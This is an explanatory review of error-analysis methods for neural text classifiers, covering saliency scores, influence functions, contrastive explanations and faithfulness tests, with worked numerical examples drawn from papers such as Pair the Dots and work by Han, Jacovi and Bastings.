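# Error analysis of neural text classifiers: finding the words that misled the model and the training examples behind them

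## The problem, the method in outline, and the ideas it needs

A text classifier is a program that gives a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on millions of numbers that are adjusted during training on labelled examples, so when a network gives a wrong label, there is no written rule to inspect. Error analysis means trying to find which words in the input pushed the network towards the wrong label, and which training examples led it to treat those words that way.

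In *Pair the Dots*, Yuxian Meng and colleagues (2020) combined the two questions in one calculation and tried it on a sentence from a film review. The sentence begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film" and goes on to recommend lowering one's expectations. Most readers would consider it negative, but the model labelled it positive. According to the calculation, "best" mattered most for the positive label. The word is usually praise, but here it is part of the idiom "the best way to" and doesn't praise the film.

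The calculation then returned the five training sentences most responsible for the weight on "best". Four contain the word, including one with the phrase "another best of the year selection" and one that opens with "the best way to describe it", the same idiom as in the misclassified review. The fifth calls a film one of the greatest its reviewer has seen. A plausible explanation is that "best" appeared mainly in favourable training reviews, so the model treated it as a sign of a positive review even where it expressed no praise. Five sentences are too few to confirm this, which would require counting how often "best" also appears in negative reviews across the whole training set.

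Meng and colleagues ran the same calculation for the gold (correct) label, which here is negative. It returned a quite different set of training sentences, in which the responsible words were "shallower", "below", "minimum", "lower" and "forget". So the model had also learned language of disappointment that fits "lowering your expectations", but "best" outweighed it.

The question behind the method is which parts of which training examples make the model attend to which part of a test text. The procedure has three steps:

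1. For each word of the misclassified text, compute how strongly it affects the model's score for the wrong label. This number is the word's saliency. Keep the word with the highest value.
2. For each training example, estimate how the saliency of that word would change if the example counted slightly more in training, and rank the examples by the result. The estimate comes from influence functions, a statistical tool that makes it unnecessary to retrain the model.
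3. In the top-ranked examples, take out one word at a time and estimate how much of the example's influence goes with it. The words that account for most of it are the responsible ones.

In *Pair the Dots*, a model "attends to" a word if the score for a label is sensitive to that word. The paper does not use attention weights for its explanations. These weights come from attention, a component of many neural networks, which computes how much each word's representation draws on the other words. Researchers have often read the weights as explanations, but this reading is disputed. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods, cites several papers with contradictory findings.

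The evidence for this use of the method is thin. The error analysis in *Pair the Dots* consists of the one sentence about the film, which shows what a diagnosis looks like but not how often such a diagnosis is right. The paper's accuracy figures come from other experiments, in which the group altered training texts to make predictions wrong or correct them. The paper also does not seem to have been published at a conference or in a journal. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as an October 2020 preprint on its *Yuxian Meng* page, last updated in July 2024. The ACL Anthology, which collects papers from the main conferences on language processing, does not list it among the 2020 to 2023 entries on its own *Yuxian Meng* page.

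### From tokens to a label

A neural classifier splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that represents the token at the model's input. Further layers turn these vectors into higher-level representations that capture patterns of context, as described in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021). In these layers, "best" could come to affect the prediction differently beside "way" than beside "film", if the network has learned the distinction in training.

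The last layer produces one score per label. An operation called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Madsen and colleagues give the example of the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Its gold label is negative, but their example model gives negative a probability of only 0.18 and positive 0.82. Scores of 1.5 for positive and 0 for negative would produce these values, because *e*^1.5 is about 4.48, *e*^0 is 1, and 4.48 / 5.48 is about 0.82.

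Training needs a measure of how bad such an output is. This is the loss, and for classifiers it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the gold label:

loss = −log *p*(gold label | text)

For the suspense drama, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.71. For another of the survey's examples, "we never feel anything for these characters", the model gives the gold label a probability of 0.95, so the loss is about 0.05. Training lowers the average loss over all training examples by changing the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its layers, a little at a time.

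The gradient determines the direction of each change. It is a list of derivatives, one for each number that could change, and each derivative is the rate at which the output changes with that number. If the derivative of the positive score with respect to one number in the embedding of "handsome" is 0.4, raising that number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.004. The result is approximate because the network is not linear, so the derivative changes as the number changes.

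Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, while gradient-based saliency uses the gradient of a label's score with respect to the embeddings, with the parameters fixed. The tracing step in *Pair the Dots* connects the two by estimating how a saliency value would change if the parameters changed. The first step must therefore use a saliency method that can be differentiated again, as Sun and colleagues state.

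Gradients suit text less well than images because words are discrete, whereas a pixel's brightness can change slightly. The gradient describes the effect of small changes to a word's embedding, which generally produce vectors that don't correspond to any word. Deleting or replacing a word is a much larger change, and the gradient may not predict its effect well.

### Pretraining, BERT and the datasets

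Most classifiers of this kind start from a network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune the network, which means they continue training it on a smaller set of labelled examples for their task. BERT, a network that Google researchers released in 2018, learned during pretraining to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. To turn BERT into a classifier, developers add a small output layer that produces the label scores and fine-tune the combined network.

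In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) built a sentiment classifier from BERT. They kept the first eight of its twelve layers fixed and fine-tuned the last four and the output layer on 10,000 sentences from film reviews. The model labelled 89.6% of 872 held-out sentences correctly, which leaves about 90 errors to explain.

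Pretraining also limits what the tracing can find. The method searches for responsible examples only in the labelled fine-tuning set. If BERT learned to link "best" with approval during pretraining, the text that created the link is not among the candidates, but the ranking will still put some fine-tuning example at the top.

Six datasets recur in the experiments on these methods. Two are for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis).

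| Dataset | Texts and labels |
|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Single sentences from film reviews; the common two-label version, SST-2, has positive and negative |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews from the website of that name, positive or negative |
| AG News | Short news items in four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology |
| MNLI | 393,000 premise–hypothesis pairs from ten genres: entailment, neutral or contradiction |
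| HANS | 30,000 premise–hypothesis pairs that test whether a model mistakes shared words for entailment |
| CivilComments | Reader comments from news sites, toxic or not toxic |

The sizes of MNLI and HANS come from Han and colleagues. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments, so a model that relies only on shared words will get about half of the pairs wrong.

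### Explaining from the test text and from the training set

The review by Sun and colleagues sorts explanation methods by where they look for the cause of a prediction. Test-focused methods identify the responsible parts of the input, and saliency is the standard example. Training-focused methods identify the responsible training examples. Hybrid methods do both, and the review lists only one, *Pair the Dots*. That listing is weak evidence of the preprint's standing, because Meng and two others co-wrote both the preprint and the review. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, by Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), also combines the two approaches and had appeared three months before the review.

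One reason to combine them is that a saliency map, as Han and colleagues point out, may show which inputs were important to the model, but not why. In the film review, the map highlights "best", which could have several causes. The training set may contain hundreds of favourable sentences with "best" and hardly any unfavourable ones, a few negative reviews containing "best" may be mislabelled, or the association may come from pretraining. Someone repairing the model would add new examples in the first case and correct labels in the second, but the highlighted word doesn't show which repair is needed.

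Saliency is also weak on tasks where the label depends on how words relate to each other. Han and colleagues give the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" with the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager", for which their model correctly predicted entailment. Highlighting single words explains little here, since both sentences are about the same people and the same act. The influential training examples were more informative. They seemed unrelated in subject, but in all of them the premise and hypothesis shared much of their wording (one paired "Because you're having fun" with an exact copy of itself). This suggested that the model might be relying on shared words and not on the relation between active and passive sentences.

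A person had to notice that pattern, however, and patterns are not always as visible as a repeated sentence. An influential example is a whole text, with nothing to mark the part that made it influential. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give the example of a toxic-tweet classifier that has wrongly learned to associate exclamation marks and features of African American English with toxicity. The hypothetical test message is "yo! that's sick", which is friendly. One of the influential training examples is "shut up!", and anyone who reads it will assume that the rude phrase made it influential. But the two texts have the exclamation mark in common, and the false association becomes plain once a method highlights that mark in the training example. Pezeshkpour and colleagues add that training texts can be long, so reading them whole in search of a pattern takes time.

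Han and colleagues analyzed a misclassified review using both a saliency map of its text and a ranking of training examples. Their ranking measures each example's influence on the model's prediction as a whole, so it does not depend on which word the map highlights. Meng and colleagues measure influence on the saliency of a chosen word, and the two rankings can differ. For example, a training sentence that praises a film as enjoyable might raise the positive score of the "best way" review through the word "enjoying" without changing the saliency of "best". It would then rank high as a cause of the wrong label but low as a cause of the saliency of "best".

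## Computing saliency for the wrong label

The first step of the method computes a saliency score for every token of a misclassified text. Meng and colleagues begin with *S*, the probability the model gives a chosen label. In error analysis that label is the wrong one, y′, so for the film review *S* is the probability of "positive".

*S* depends on all the embeddings in the text together. Take one token, hold the others fixed, and let **e** be its embedding. The gradient of *S* with respect to **e** is

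**w** = ∇ₑ*S*

This vector has one entry per dimension of the embedding. If the embedding moves from **e** to a nearby vector **e\***, the first-order Taylor expansion (the straight-line approximation) gives

*S*(**e\***) ≈ *S*(**e**) + **w** · (**e\*** − **e**)

where the dot means: multiply matching entries and add the results. Collecting the terms without **e\*** into a constant *b* = *S*(**e**) − **w** · **e** gives the form that appears in *Pair the Dots*:

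*S*(**e\***) ≈ **w** · **e\*** + *b*

Meng and colleagues define the saliency as **w** itself. To rank the tokens they need a single number for each, so they add up the entries:

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

where *n* is the number of dimensions. The token with the highest *s*(*x*) goes on to the tracing step.

The notation changes in the applications, where they write that they identify the salient region from ∇θ**w**, with θ standing for the model's parameters. That would be the derivative of the saliency with respect to the parameters, which belongs to the tracing step. It has an entry for every pairing of an embedding dimension with a parameter, so it doesn't rank words by itself. The extra ∇θ is probably a slip, and anyone reimplementing the method should rank the tokens by *s*(*x*) as defined above.

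### The trouble with adding up the gradient

The sum *s*(*x*) is the rate at which *S* would rise if every dimension of the embedding rose by the same small amount. That particular change has no obvious significance, because training starts from random numbers and any dimension could just as well have come out with its sign reversed.

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have only two dimensions, and that the gradient is (0.4, −0.3) for "best" and (0.1, 0.2) for "hope". The entries sum to 0.1 for "best" and 0.3 for "hope", so "hope" ranks first. A developer then reverses the sign of the second dimension in every embedding and adds a step that reverses it back before the first layer. The network still gives the same probabilities for every text. But the second entry of each gradient has also changed sign, so the sums are now 0.7 for "best" and −0.1 for "hope", and "best" ranks first.

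The usual remedy is to multiply the gradient by the embedding, a score known as gradient × input:

**w** · **e** = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

Let the original embeddings be (2, 1) for "best" and (1, 0.5) for "hope". The reversal changes the sign of both the gradient entry and the embedding entry, so their product stays the same.

| Score | "best", original axes | "hope", original axes | "best", one axis reversed | "hope", one axis reversed |
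|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradient | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The last two rows are norms, which measure the gradient's size. L1 adds the absolute values of the entries, and L2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Reversing an axis changes neither norm, but rotating the axes can change L1, and stretching a single axis can change both. None of these operations changes gradient × input, as long as the network undoes them before its first layer.

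The Taylor expansion is another reason to prefer the product. Setting **e\*** to the zero vector, which amounts to erasing the word, gives *S*(**e**) − *S*(**0**) ≈ **w** · **e**. Gradient × input therefore estimates how much the wrong label's probability would drop if the word were erased, whereas the plain sum has no comparable interpretation.

The product also depends on an arbitrary reference point, the zero vector. If the developer added the same constant vector to every embedding and subtracted it again before the first layer, **w** would stay the same, but **e** and the product would change. A trained network may not treat a vector of zeros as "no word". Madsen and colleagues report a related objection, that the input does not directly relate to the model, so multiplying by it can make an explanation less faithful.

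Only an experiment can show how often the sum and the product pick different words in a trained classifier, and Meng and colleagues do not compare the two.

### Signs, norms and integrated gradients

The variants are easier to compare on a simplified film review. Suppose that "best" adds 2.0 to the positive logit (a logit is a label's score before softmax), that "lowering" adds 1.2 to the negative logit, and that the other words add nothing. The gold label is negative. Softmax gives

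*p*(positive) = *e*^2.0 / (*e*^2.0 + *e*^1.2) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.32) = 0.69

so the model gets it wrong. To find the saliency of "best", multiply its embedding by a factor *m*, which is 1 in the actual text and 0 if the word is wiped out, and assume that its contribution to the logit grows in proportion. The derivative of *p*(positive) with respect to *m*, taken at *m* = 1, is exactly gradient × input. With two labels, *p*(positive) changes at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21 for each unit by which the positive logit gains on the negative one. The score of "best" is therefore 2.0 × 0.214 = +0.43, and that of "lowering" is −1.2 × 0.214 = −0.26.

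These values only approximate the effect of removing a word. Removing "best" lowers *p*(positive) by 0.46, to 0.23, while the gradient predicted a drop of 0.43. Removing "lowering" raises it by 0.19, to 0.88, while the gradient predicted a gain of 0.26. The softmax is the only nonlinear part of this toy model, and the errors can be much larger in a network with many nonlinear layers.

A norm has no sign, so, as Madsen and colleagues note, a map of gradient norms can't separate words that pushed towards the explained label from words that pushed against it. This is a serious loss in error analysis. "Best" caused the mistake and "lowering" nearly prevented it, but a norm would show both as important words, one somewhat more than the other.

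Han and colleagues keep the sign for this reason. They also explain the label that the model predicted, which is wrong on a misclassified text, instead of the gold label. They start from the loss for the predicted label, −log *p*(y′), and their score is −∇ₑ(loss) · **e**. This equals gradient × input on the probability, divided by *p*(y′). They then scale the scores so that the absolute values in a text add up to 1, which cancels the division by *p*(y′). In the simplified review, "best" gets +0.625 and "lowering" gets −0.375 with either the loss or the probability.

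Integrated gradients deals with a different weakness. A gradient describes the model only at the text itself, and a word can matter a great deal where the gradient is zero. Imagine a unit in the network whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as "best" goes from nothing to half strength and then stays flat. At full strength its gradient is 0, yet removing the word would take the whole output away. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient over many points between an uninformative baseline **b** and the actual input:

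score = (**e** − **b**) · average of ∇*S* at **b** + (*i*/*k*)(**e** − **b**), for *i* = 1, 2, …, *k*

All tokens move from their baselines together. Madsen and colleagues describe the two properties that motivated the formula, sensitivity and completeness. Sensitivity means that a feature gets a nonzero score if changing it changes the output. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. In the simplified review, the baseline wipes out both words, and *p*(positive) starts at 0.50. The integrated gradients are +0.47 for "best" and −0.28 for "lowering", which add up to 0.19, the rise from 0.50 to 0.69, whereas the gradient × input scores add up to 0.17.

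Integrated gradients requires *k* gradient calculations instead of one, and someone has to choose the baseline. For text, a common choice is a sequence of padding tokens, which are normally used to bring short texts up to a standard length. None of these scores has displaced the others. For example, Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, offer gradient saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion (hiding parts of the input) side by side for a language model of 7 billion parameters.

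Meng and colleagues say they chose gradients because the tracing step requires a method that can be differentiated with respect to the training examples. In their view, this ruled out three other well-known methods they considered: LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the text, and LRP and DeepLIFT, which pass the output score back through the layers.

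This is a reason to use gradients, but not to add up their entries. Gradient × input and integrated gradients multiply the same gradients by embeddings, so they can be differentiated too. The case against LRP also looks weaker than it did in 2020, since later work computes it as a modified form of gradient × input in a single backward pass.

### What the choice of label changes

With two labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so a change in an embedding that raises the probability of "positive" lowers that of "negative" by the same amount. The gradient for one label is therefore the negative of the gradient for the other. In the simplified review, the scores for "positive" are +0.43 and −0.26, and those for "negative" are −0.43 and +0.26. The signs also flip for the plain sum and for integrated gradients. Saliency maps that use absolute values or norms are identical for the two labels.

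A two-label classifier therefore has only one saliency map, and asking about the wrong label reverses the sign of every score without adding information. This applies to both of Han and colleagues' models, because they merged the neutral and contradiction labels of MNLI into a single "non-entailment" label. The choice of label still affects which word goes on to the tracing step if words are ranked by signed score, since "best" scores highest for "positive" and "lowering" scores highest for "negative". Someone who picks the word with the largest norm will trace "best" for either label, and may take it for evidence in favour of the gold label.

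The same point applies to the two lists of training sentences that Meng and colleagues print for the film review, one for each label. They do not specify whether the example comes from the two-label or the five-label version of SST. If it comes from the two-label version, the lists trace the highest and lowest scores in a single saliency map.

The saliency maps for the two labels are mirror images when computed from probabilities, but not when computed from logits. In the simplified review, the derivative of the positive logit is 2.0 for "best" and 0 for "lowering", while the derivative of the negative logit is 0 for "best" and 1.2 for "lowering". The map for the positive logit therefore omits "lowering", although that word affected the outcome. Two people who compute saliency for the wrong label may get different maps from the same model if one uses probabilities and the other uses logits.

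With a third label the symmetry goes. Add a neutral label with a logit of 0, and the probabilities become 0.63 for positive, 0.28 for negative and 0.09 for neutral. Each word's score for a label now follows from a general formula:

score = *p*(label) × (the word's effect on that label's logit − its average effect on all logits, weighted by probability)

The average effect of "best" is 0.63 × 2.0 = 1.26. Its score for "positive" is 0.63 × (2.0 − 1.26) = +0.47. Its score for "negative" is 0.28 × (0 − 1.26), which comes to −0.36 with the unrounded probability.

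| Explained label | "best" | "lowering" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, two labels | +0.43 | −0.26 |
| Negative, two labels | −0.43 | +0.26 |
| Positive, three labels | +0.47 | −0.21 |
| Negative, three labels | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Neutral, three labels | −0.11 | −0.03 |

A word's scores still add up to zero across the labels, but the wrong label no longer gains exactly what the gold label loses. The word "best" adds 0.47 to the score for "positive" and subtracts 0.36 from "negative" and 0.11 from "neutral". The map for the wrong label shows only the sum of those two losses.

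The mixing does little harm in this example because "best" ranks first either way, but it can put the wrong word on top. Suppose a model classifies a business story about a chip maker as science and technology. The word "company" adds 1.5 to the logits of both business and science, "chip" adds 0.4 to science alone, and the logits of world and sports stay at 0. The model then assigns a probability of 0.51 to science and 0.34 to business. Gradient × input for science is 0.12 for "company" and 0.10 for "chip", so "company" ranks first in the wrong-label map.

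But "company" can't explain the error. It favored science and business equally over world and sports. Science would still beat business without it, but the two would tie without "chip." Tracing "company" back to the training set would lead to examples that taught the model something reasonable.

### Why this label and not that one

The remedy is to ask why the model chose the wrong label over the gold label, and to compute saliency for the difference between their logits:

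contrastive score = ∇ₑ(logit of the wrong label − logit of the gold label) · **e**

For the chip maker example, this gives 0 for "company" and 0.4 for "chip". For the film review, it gives 2.0 for "best" and −1.2 for "lowering", with or without the neutral label.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, brought this idea to text classifiers from philosophy and social science, where researchers have argued that people usually explain an event by contrast with an alternative. They call the event the fact and the alternative the foil. Their example is a hiring decision. A candidate got the job partly because she applied, but nobody would mention the application when asked why the firm hired her rather than someone else who had also applied. To analyze errors they take the model's wrong prediction as the fact and the gold label as the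 foil. (Their symbol y′ stands for the foil, so it marks the gold label where Meng and colleagues use it for the wrong one.)

The method works on **h**, the network's vector for the whole text just before the output layer. The output layer has one weight vector per label, and a label's logit is the dot product of its weight vector with **h**. Jacovi and colleagues subtract the foil's weight vector from the fact's to get a direction **u**. The fact's logit is higher than the foil's exactly when **u** · **h** is positive. Any part of **h** perpendicular to **u** adds the same amount to both logits, so they discard it by projecting **h** onto **u**.

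To score a word, they mask it and compare a normalized probability before and after:

score = *p*(fact) / (*p*(fact) + *p*(foil)), before masking − the same ratio after masking

The ratio does not depend on any other label. In the simplified film review, it is 0.69 with or without a neutral label. Masking "best" lowers it to 0.23, a score of +0.46, and masking "lowering" raises it to 0.88, a score of −0.19. The derivatives of the ratio are +0.43 for "best" and −0.26 for "lowering", the same as with two labels, so using the ratio reduces a classifier with any number of labels to the two in question.

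Their experiments on short biographies, which a model had to sort into 27 professions, showed how much the foil matters. They masked names and pronouns and measured the effect on texts that the model had labelled "paralegal". The average score was about 10.5% with "attorney" as the foil, 1.2% with "accountant" and 0.02% with "composer". Only 9% of the paralegals in the data are men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. The model apparently used signs of gender mainly to tell apart two jobs whose descriptions otherwise look alike. A saliency map for "paralegal" alone would not show which alternative the names and pronouns counted against.

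Jacovi and colleagues have thinner evidence on errors. They ranked every word and pair of words in the hypothesis for inference examples that the model had got wrong, and they show four cases. The ordinary explanation usually picked the same words as the contrastive explanation with the gold label as foil. The two differed in a case where the premise has men in jerseys trying to score a goal, the hypothesis has men with jerseys "in a bar, watching a soccer match", and the model predicted "neutral". Jacovi and colleagues judged the model's reasoning sound and considered "bar" a good reason to prefer "neutral" to "entailment". They suggest that such saliency maps could help to find wrong gold labels. This matters in any error analysis because an apparent model error may be the annotator's.

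### Which difference to take

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extended the approach to models that predict the next token, where the "labels" are tens of thousands of possible tokens. It defined contrastive versions of three standard scores. Two use the gradient of the difference between the outputs for the target (what the model produced) and the foil (the alternative), instead of the gradient of a single output, and then take either its L1 norm or its product with the embedding. The third is computed by erasing an input token and subtracting the effect on the foil from the effect on the target. These definitions apply directly to classifiers.

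Their opening example is "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continued with "barking". An ordinary map tends to highlight "from", because that word calls for a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive map highlights "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking".

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the maps help people predict the model's choices. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw unfinished sentences with two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 preferred. Yin and Neubig chose the examples so that the model was right half the time.

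| Explanation shown | All examples | Examples where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% |

The contrastive versions did better overall, and Yin and Neubig found the difference statistically significant. The last column matters most for error analysis. Random guessing would give 50%, so even with the best maps the students could hardly tell when the model would go wrong. The task differs from diagnosis, where one already knows that the model erred, but the results suggest that people cannot easily recognize a model's mistakes from a saliency map.

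Subtracting probabilities instead of logits can hide the contrast between target and foil. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *The Unheard Alternative*, a study of speech translation. When an English speaker says "I am curious", the Italian translation must use either the feminine "curiosa" or the masculine "curioso", and they wanted to know which parts of the recording drive that choice. They masked pieces of the audio and computed the change in the target's probability minus the change in the foil's. If the target is far more probable than the foil, the second term is almost zero, so the result barely depends on the foil. For translation into French, these maps had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary, non-contrastive ones, compared with only 0.33 for maps based on the ratio of Jacovi and colleagues.

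The same can happen in a classifier with many labels. Suppose the wrong label has a probability of 0.90 and the gold label 0.001. Masking either of two words lowers the wrong label's probability to 0.60, but masking the first also raises the gold label's probability to 0.02, while masking the second leaves it at 0.001.

| Score | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the wrong label's probability | 0.30 | 0.30 |
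| Difference of the two changes in probability | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Change in the ratio | 0.031 | 0.001 |
| Change in the logit difference | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Only the scores in the last two rows distinguish the word that kept the gold label down from the word that did not. These two scores always rank single words in the same order, because the ratio rises and falls with the logit difference. Conti and colleagues tested their preference for the ratio only on speech and left other tasks to future work, but the arithmetic is the same for text. The problem can't occur with two labels, because the ratio is then the probability itself and the difference of the changes is twice the ordinary score.

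The method of Meng and colleagues could also use a contrastive score. One could replace *S* with the logit difference, which is also differentiable, and leave the rest of the calculation as it is. This would gain little for two-label sentiment, but it could change which word one traces when classifying the four topics of AG News.

### Contrastive maps of language models' wrong answers

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test on wrong answers in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They studied failures of small open language models, mostly with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (acting as an agent over long inputs), MATH, and EvalPlus (writing code). For each failure, they explained the logit difference between a wrong token and a correct alternative. They used AttnLRP instead of plain gradients. AttnLRP is a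 version of LRP for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models.

In a classifier, the two answers to compare are given in advance, but in free text someone has to find them. Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which the answer left a correct path. Four language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked those on which at least two agreed. Substituting the alternative token had to put the answer back on a correct path, and the wrong token's logit had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which made the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely.

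Roughly 196 of 926 failures met these conditions (20.8% of 265 cases on IFEval, 17.0% of 300 on GAIA2, 40.7% of 91 on MATH and 19.6% of 270 on EvalPlus). The results therefore describe errors that depend on a single token and leave out errors that build up over many steps.

Within that fifth, the map of input tokens was enough to show the failure in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Two of the researchers checked each finding independently, but they already knew the right answer, which makes it easier to find a reason for a mistake. On MATH, a substantial share of the failures remained unexplained. In one case, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and added 0 as the next digit, where 1 was correct. Highlighting the input cannot show this error because it lies in the calculation, and no word in the problem pushes a model towards a 0.

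The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. One prompt's instructions were to write a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote a comma after its first phrase. The word "commas" in the prompt counted clearly against writing that comma in the saliency map of a 4-billion-parameter model, but not in the smallest model's map.

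The procedure in *Pair the Dots* handles this pattern poorly because it keeps the word with the highest score for the wrong label. A word that the model wrongly ignored has a score near zero, so it will never rank first in a plain or a contrastive map. Finding it means starting with the words that should have favoured the gold label and checking whether their scores are negative enough. In the film review, that would mean asking why "lowering your expectations" had so little influence, as well as why the model relied so heavily on "best".

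## Whether the saliency map shows what the model relied on

The saliency map of the film review ranks "best" highest for the label "positive", but this alone does not show that "best" caused the error. Different saliency methods can give the same word in the same text very different scores. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared four kinds of map for one SST-2 sentence and one BERT classifier. The L2 norm of the gradient gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients placed it in between. A developer who suspected that the model had tied a person's name to a label would not know which map to trust.

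The developer wants a saliency map with high faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used. Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly from the network, so they test it indirectly. Madsen and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on how to do so.

### Sensitivity and removal

A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in a word's embedding. In this narrow sense, as Han and colleagues point out, gradients are faithful by construction. Error analysis usually asks about a much larger change: would the model still have given the wrong label without the word? Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define a word's importance by that change:

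importance = *p*(predicted label | text) − *p*(predicted label | text without the word)

Measuring each word's importance by removing it takes one run of the model per word, whereas gradient × input needs only one forward and one backward pass for the whole text. Feng and colleagues used the gradient as a shortcut, and in their experiments it selected the same words for removal as the full calculation did.

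A word's gradient × input can still differ from the effect of removing the word because of saturation, the flattening of the output that integrated gradients is meant to correct for. If "best" adds 7 to the positive logit and the other words add nothing, its gradient × input is only about 0.006, although removing it would lower the probability of "positive" from 0.999 to 0.50. With two labels, this does not change the ranking of the words, because the final softmax shrinks all their scores by the same factor. Saturation deeper in the network can change the ranking, and so can interactions between words.

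Two words, "best" and "enjoying", might together add 2 to the positive logit, and they could combine in at least four ways. The table shows each word's score for the positive logit, followed by the drop in that logit when one or both words are removed.

| How the words combine | Gradient × input, each word | Integrated gradients, each word | Drop without one word | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
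| Each adds 1 in proportion to its strength | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Each adds 1, but half its strength is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either word is enough for the full 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The model needs both words for the 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, the gradient misses both words and removal finds them. In the third row, removing one word at a time also finds nothing, because the remaining word produces the full effect by itself. In the last row, which might describe an idiom, removal credits each word with the whole effect. Integrated gradients assigns 1 to each word in every row. Its scores are the same whether deleting "best" changes nothing or removes the entire effect, so the developer can't use them to determine whether deleting "best" would have prevented the error.

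A saliency map can be right about one kind of change and wrong about another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness relative to a given model, family of interventions (such as masking a token) and tolerance. The map's scores must predict the effects of the interventions, and the interventions must be valid, which for masking means that the model saw masked contexts in training. The paper argues that gradients fail the first condition and masking fails the second. The effect of removing a word is thus not a sure measure of how much the model relied on it, since part of that effect may come from the strange sentence left behind.

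### Removing the words that seem not to matter

Feng and colleagues found that models can behave strangely on inputs with words removed. They repeatedly removed the word with the lowest gradient × input score for the predicted label, as long as the prediction stayed the same. If low scores mark unimportant words, the remaining words should be the ones that support the prediction. They ran this on SNLI (inference pairs similar to those in MNLI), on SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) and on questions about pictures, using models that predate BERT.

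The SNLI hypotheses shrank to 1.5 words on average. "Two man is dancing on the street" became "dancing", and the model still predicted "contradiction", though the probability fell from 0.98 to 0.71. Crowd workers, however, labelled 76% of the entailment pairs correctly when they saw the full hypotheses and 28% when they saw the reduced ones. Their accuracy fell from 76% to 61% on contradictions and barely changed on neutral pairs.

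A saliency map that looks odd may accurately describe a model that behaves oddly. Feng and colleagues mostly attribute such maps to the models rather than to errors in the saliency scores. In one SQuAD example, the question was where the Broncos practiced for the Super Bowl, and the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. The model gave the same answer without that word, so the score was correct, but the model's confidence should have dropped once the question no longer named a team. When Feng and colleagues trained the models to have low confidence on reduced inputs, the shortest SQuAD questions that kept their answer grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average, with no loss of accuracy.

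They also found that a word's place in the importance ranking can depend on another word that hardly seems to matter, which is harder to excuse. They shortened a question about who had won a free advertisement by repeatedly deleting the least important word. After each deletion they recomputed the importance of every remaining word, this time by actually removing it. At one step "advertisement" was the most important word, but after the next deletion it was the least important. It is unknown whether misclassified texts are more or less prone to this, and the comparison with crowd workers used only examples that the models had classified correctly.

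### Planting the cause in advance

A more direct test is to train a model to rely on a known feature of the text and check whether the saliency map highlights it. Bastings and colleagues did this with shortcuts, simple rules that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the task. They copied real texts, inserted tokens that occur nowhere else, and set the labels according to these tokens. The artificial examples made each dataset 20% larger.

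In the simplest version, a single token determines the label. In a harder version, that token determines the label only if a second token is also present, and in the hardest, the label depends on the order of two tokens. Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned these rules. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing.

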